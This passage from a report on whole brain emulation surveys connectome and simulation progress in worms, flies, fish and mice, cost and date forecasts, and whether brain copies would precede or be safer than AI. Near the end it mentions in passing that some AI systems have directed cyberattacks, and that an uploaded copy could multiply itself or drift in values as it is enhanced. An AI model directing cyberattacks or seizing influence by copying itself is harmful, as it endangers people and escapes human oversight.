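| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | Single circuits | Steadying the eyes, following moving scenery |
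| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex | None, only activity |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Whole brain with guessed wiring | None, only activity |

Biologists published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, but no one has yet faithfully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a community project, has built a virtual worm that crawls, though in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends no signals back to the nervous system. BAAIWorm, the model that cannot learn, added this feedback in 2024. Its virtual worm zigzags towards the source of a chemical, as a real worm does.

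Progress has been slow partly because the wiring diagram leaves out a lot. In one experiment, researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Recordings are incomplete too. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict their neurons' activity for about 20 time steps. Extending this to 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take data from about 8,400 worms.

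Critics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, replies in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm is hard to record because it bends so much as it crawls that no software can keep track of its neurons. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Larger animals can be easier to record.

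Fruit flies have provided the most striking results. In October 2024, a consortium completed the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with more than 50 million synapses. A model published the same year gave every neuron the same settings and estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. When researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding, much as it does in real flies. However, most of the simulated neurons did not fire during the test, and the model did not learn.

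In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed the fly walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model controls the body through a small number of neurons, whose effects the engineers partly chose by hand. Separate programs, already trained to imitate a fly's walk, move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that three simple rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

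The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues showed that such videos prove little. They connected the roundworm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though its wiring came from a worm. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, accepts that his company's fly is not a full copy.

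A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, it covers over 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to play the video game *Doom*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined several such demonstrations and found that most do not model the whole path from the senses to movement. The creator of one, in which the fly plays a rhythm game, said it had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. The new map should still help, because earlier brain-only models left out the nerve cord that controls the legs.

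Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so microscopes can record activity in most of the brain while the animal is alive. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain. This gives modellers both activity and wiring data from one fish, which is rare. Schons expected the full wiring diagram in 2026.

For mice and humans, the maps cover only tiny samples. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample has about 16,000 neurons, of which experts had fully checked 104 by the time of the 2025 report. In 2024, a Chinese team published a whole-brain simulation with wiring based on an MRI scan of one researcher's head, but such scans are far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and gave each neuron an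 average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

### Published costs and dates

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million might be enough. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces the human checking about 80-fold. Another is expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell brain tissue to about 20 times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. Dyes can also show which receptors the synapses contain.

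A wiring diagram is only part of an emulation. Schons gives these estimates for complete ones:

| Brain | Optimistic cost | Optimistic date | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | About $100 million | In 3 to 8 years | No range given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

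A human emulation could therefore be delayed until between about 2070 and 2100. Even the optimistic dates depend on researchers first succeeding with a small brain. The projected cost of a human emulation also depends on equipment getting cheaper. Schons estimates that at current prices, the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion.

Schons expects researchers to build the first emulations by combining data from many brains, so these dates are for a generic emulation rather than a copy of a particular person. An intelligence explosion needs a copy with a researcher's skills, which he considers a more speculative step.

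Forecasts about "digital minds" can make brain copies seem closer than they are, because the term can also cover other kinds of AI. In 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, defined as any computer systems with subjective experience, which could include a language model. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance of a digital mind by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100.

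### How long after human-level AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by a writer who posts as djbinder, argues that human-level AI will almost certainly arrive before a brain copy. Djbinder expects such AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Djbinder also considers how soon a copy could follow if AI researchers at least as good as humans existed tomorrow.

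| Step | Time needed | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Choosing experiments, replacing some with simulations | Growing neurons, 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, finding errors | Preparing and scanning each brain |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, running the equipment | Several weeks of chemical treatment |

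Each step depends on the one before, so together they take between 7 and 20 months. Djbinder puts the minimum at about six months and thinks more than a year is more realistic. These are rough estimates, because the author wrote the memo with help from Anthropic's Claude, which produced most of the appendices with the detailed cost calculations.

AI would save the most time in tracing neurons. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample, which would come to about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Software could do nearly all of that work, but it can't make a gel set faster or a neuron mature sooner. A team also has to find out on mice whether it is measuring the right things, because scanning destroys the brain and the team can't go back if it later finds that it needed to record another type of receptor.

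The equipment might cause a longer delay than the memo allows for. Scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, using faster microscopes that nobody has yet combined with the best tissue preparation. A laboratory would need 48,000 of these microscopes to finish in four months, or 96,000 to finish in two. Factories now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Djbinder assumes factories could expand production while other teams studied neurons and mice, but that would be difficult within a year unless AI could also speed up factory construction.

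A superintelligent AI might find a better way to scan a brain, but the known alternatives look unpromising. Light scatters too much to show individual synapses deep inside a living brain, and MRI signals become too weak at that scale. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but at the speeds achieved so far, scanning a human brain would take millions of years. Other methods might avoid these problems, and djbinder admits to not having searched hard for them. Still, any method would have to collect petabytes of data from the whole brain.

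Brain copies might come first if AI progress stalled just short of human level for decades. But emulation researchers would then have less help from AI, so Schons's dates would be a better guide than the memo's. His forecast already allows for AI to speed up some of the work, but he doubts that the savings would multiply across dozens of steps that each depend on the last.

### What each would cost to use

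A brain copy that arrived after other AI could still matter if it did the work better or more cheaply. At the prices used earlier, an hour of human-speed thinking by a copy costs between $8,000 and $40,000. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips that run one copy could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

A language model would use about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies price its output, to write a 2,000-word report. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the report would cost 3 to 9 cents. A brain copy running at human speed might need three hours, which would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

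This price comparison doesn't measure the quality of the work. A brain copy would be worth its price for a job that only a human mind could do. But by the time one arrived, AI could probably do research as well as people can. Engineers could also design that AI for research, whereas much of a copied brain would be busy seeing, moving and regulating a simulated body. If research by AI can produce an intelligence explosion, the explosion would probably start before the copy was ready.

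### What a halt to AI development would change

Brain copies would be more likely to come first if governments stopped AI development for a long time. If they stopped it after AI had reached human level, but still let researchers use that AI, a copy might follow within a year or two. If they stopped it now, a copy would probably take more than 20 years.

If a halt has the same chance h of collapsing each year, it lasts 1/h years on average. The chance that it lasts the T years needed to build a copy is e^(−hT). For a copy that takes 20 years, that chance is 14 percent if halts last 10 years on average, 37 percent if they last 20, and 67 percent if they last 50.

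The memo uses a similar model to ask whether spending money on emulation now would help. Finishing a short time Δ earlier raises the chance of success by about Δ × h × e^(−hT), which reaches its maximum of Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T. Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent today would make copies arrive only 0.3 months sooner, because researchers with human-level AI would soon redo most of the work. If a copy takes T = 12 months to build, the gain is at most 0.9 percentage points. Djbinder also sees only about a 1 percent chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would agree to a halt.

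A treaty that halted AI research by banning large groups of AI chips would also ban a brain copy that needed 20,000 chips, unless governments made an exception. If they did, they would have to prevent the copies from restarting AI research.

### Could brain research speed up other AI?

Emulation research might also contribute to an intelligence explosion without producing a copy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that work on emulation could first lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods. If researchers worked out how a small piece of cortex learns from a few examples, AI companies could use the method years before anyone could copy a person. On this view, an emulation project that partly succeeds could be more dangerous than one that fails or fully succeeds.

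Djbinder replies that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years. The memo cites temporal-difference learning, a way for programs to learn to predict rewards. Its inventor developed it from psychology and mathematics, and researchers found a similar signal in the brain nearly a decade later. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, owe more to studies of vision, but even they rely on a shortcut that real neurons are unlikely to use.

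The memo estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of annual world spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent of a year, so spending that money on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about 18 hours. More generous assumptions give four days.

This calculation is for a donor considering a $100 million grant, but a human emulation would cost far more. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about two and a half months. The past may also be a poor guide, because neuroscientists have never before had complete wiring diagrams to study. Djbinder considers a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI researchers five years, which would make the expected effect of neuroscience as a whole about 10 percent and roughly triple the estimate.

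The fly experiments give some support to the memo's position. A worm's wiring diagram can control a fly's legs after training, so the training probably matters more than the wiring. AI companies already know how to train networks, so they may not need to wait for the brain's methods.

### Would a human copy be safer?

Some people favour emulation because they think a copied person would be safer than an AI. A copy would start with human values, so nobody would have to define those values or put them into a machine. Its makers could also choose someone whose character others had known for decades. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it might make AI share human values, but says he is now less certain.

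But human values are not always good, and some people who behaved well as ordinary citizens became cruel when they gained power. A copy would face temptations that no human has known, such as the chance to fill an organisation with copies of itself, so we could infer little about how it would respond from its record as a person.

The first volunteers would also be unusual. Scanning would kill them, unless they had already died and had their brains preserved. Some might volunteer out of generosity or because they were terminally ill, and others to live for ever or gain influence. If the first emulations combined data from many brains, as Schons expects, there would be no single volunteer whose character anyone could check.

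The copying could also go wrong. The memo warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a small error could be enough, as a commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates with LSD. A typical dose leaves only about ten molecules in the brain for each synapse, yet drastically changes how a person thinks. Another commenter replies that LSD also affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so testing a model against such groups would reveal an error of similar size. These tests would catch many errors, but not those that appear only when a whole brain is under stress or has been learning for months.

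Djbinder argues that AI may be easier to trust than a brain copy, because developers can examine its internal activity and will have spent far more effort testing it. This comparison is too favourable to AI, because the tools for examining it are still unreliable and some AI systems have already directed cyberattacks. An accurate copy of a kind and sensible person might well be safer than today's AI, as long as nobody altered it and it had little power.

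To start an intelligence explosion, however, someone would have to make the copy far more intelligent, and its values could drift at every step. Going slowly would help only if everyone else agreed not to use the cheaper, more capable AI that already existed.
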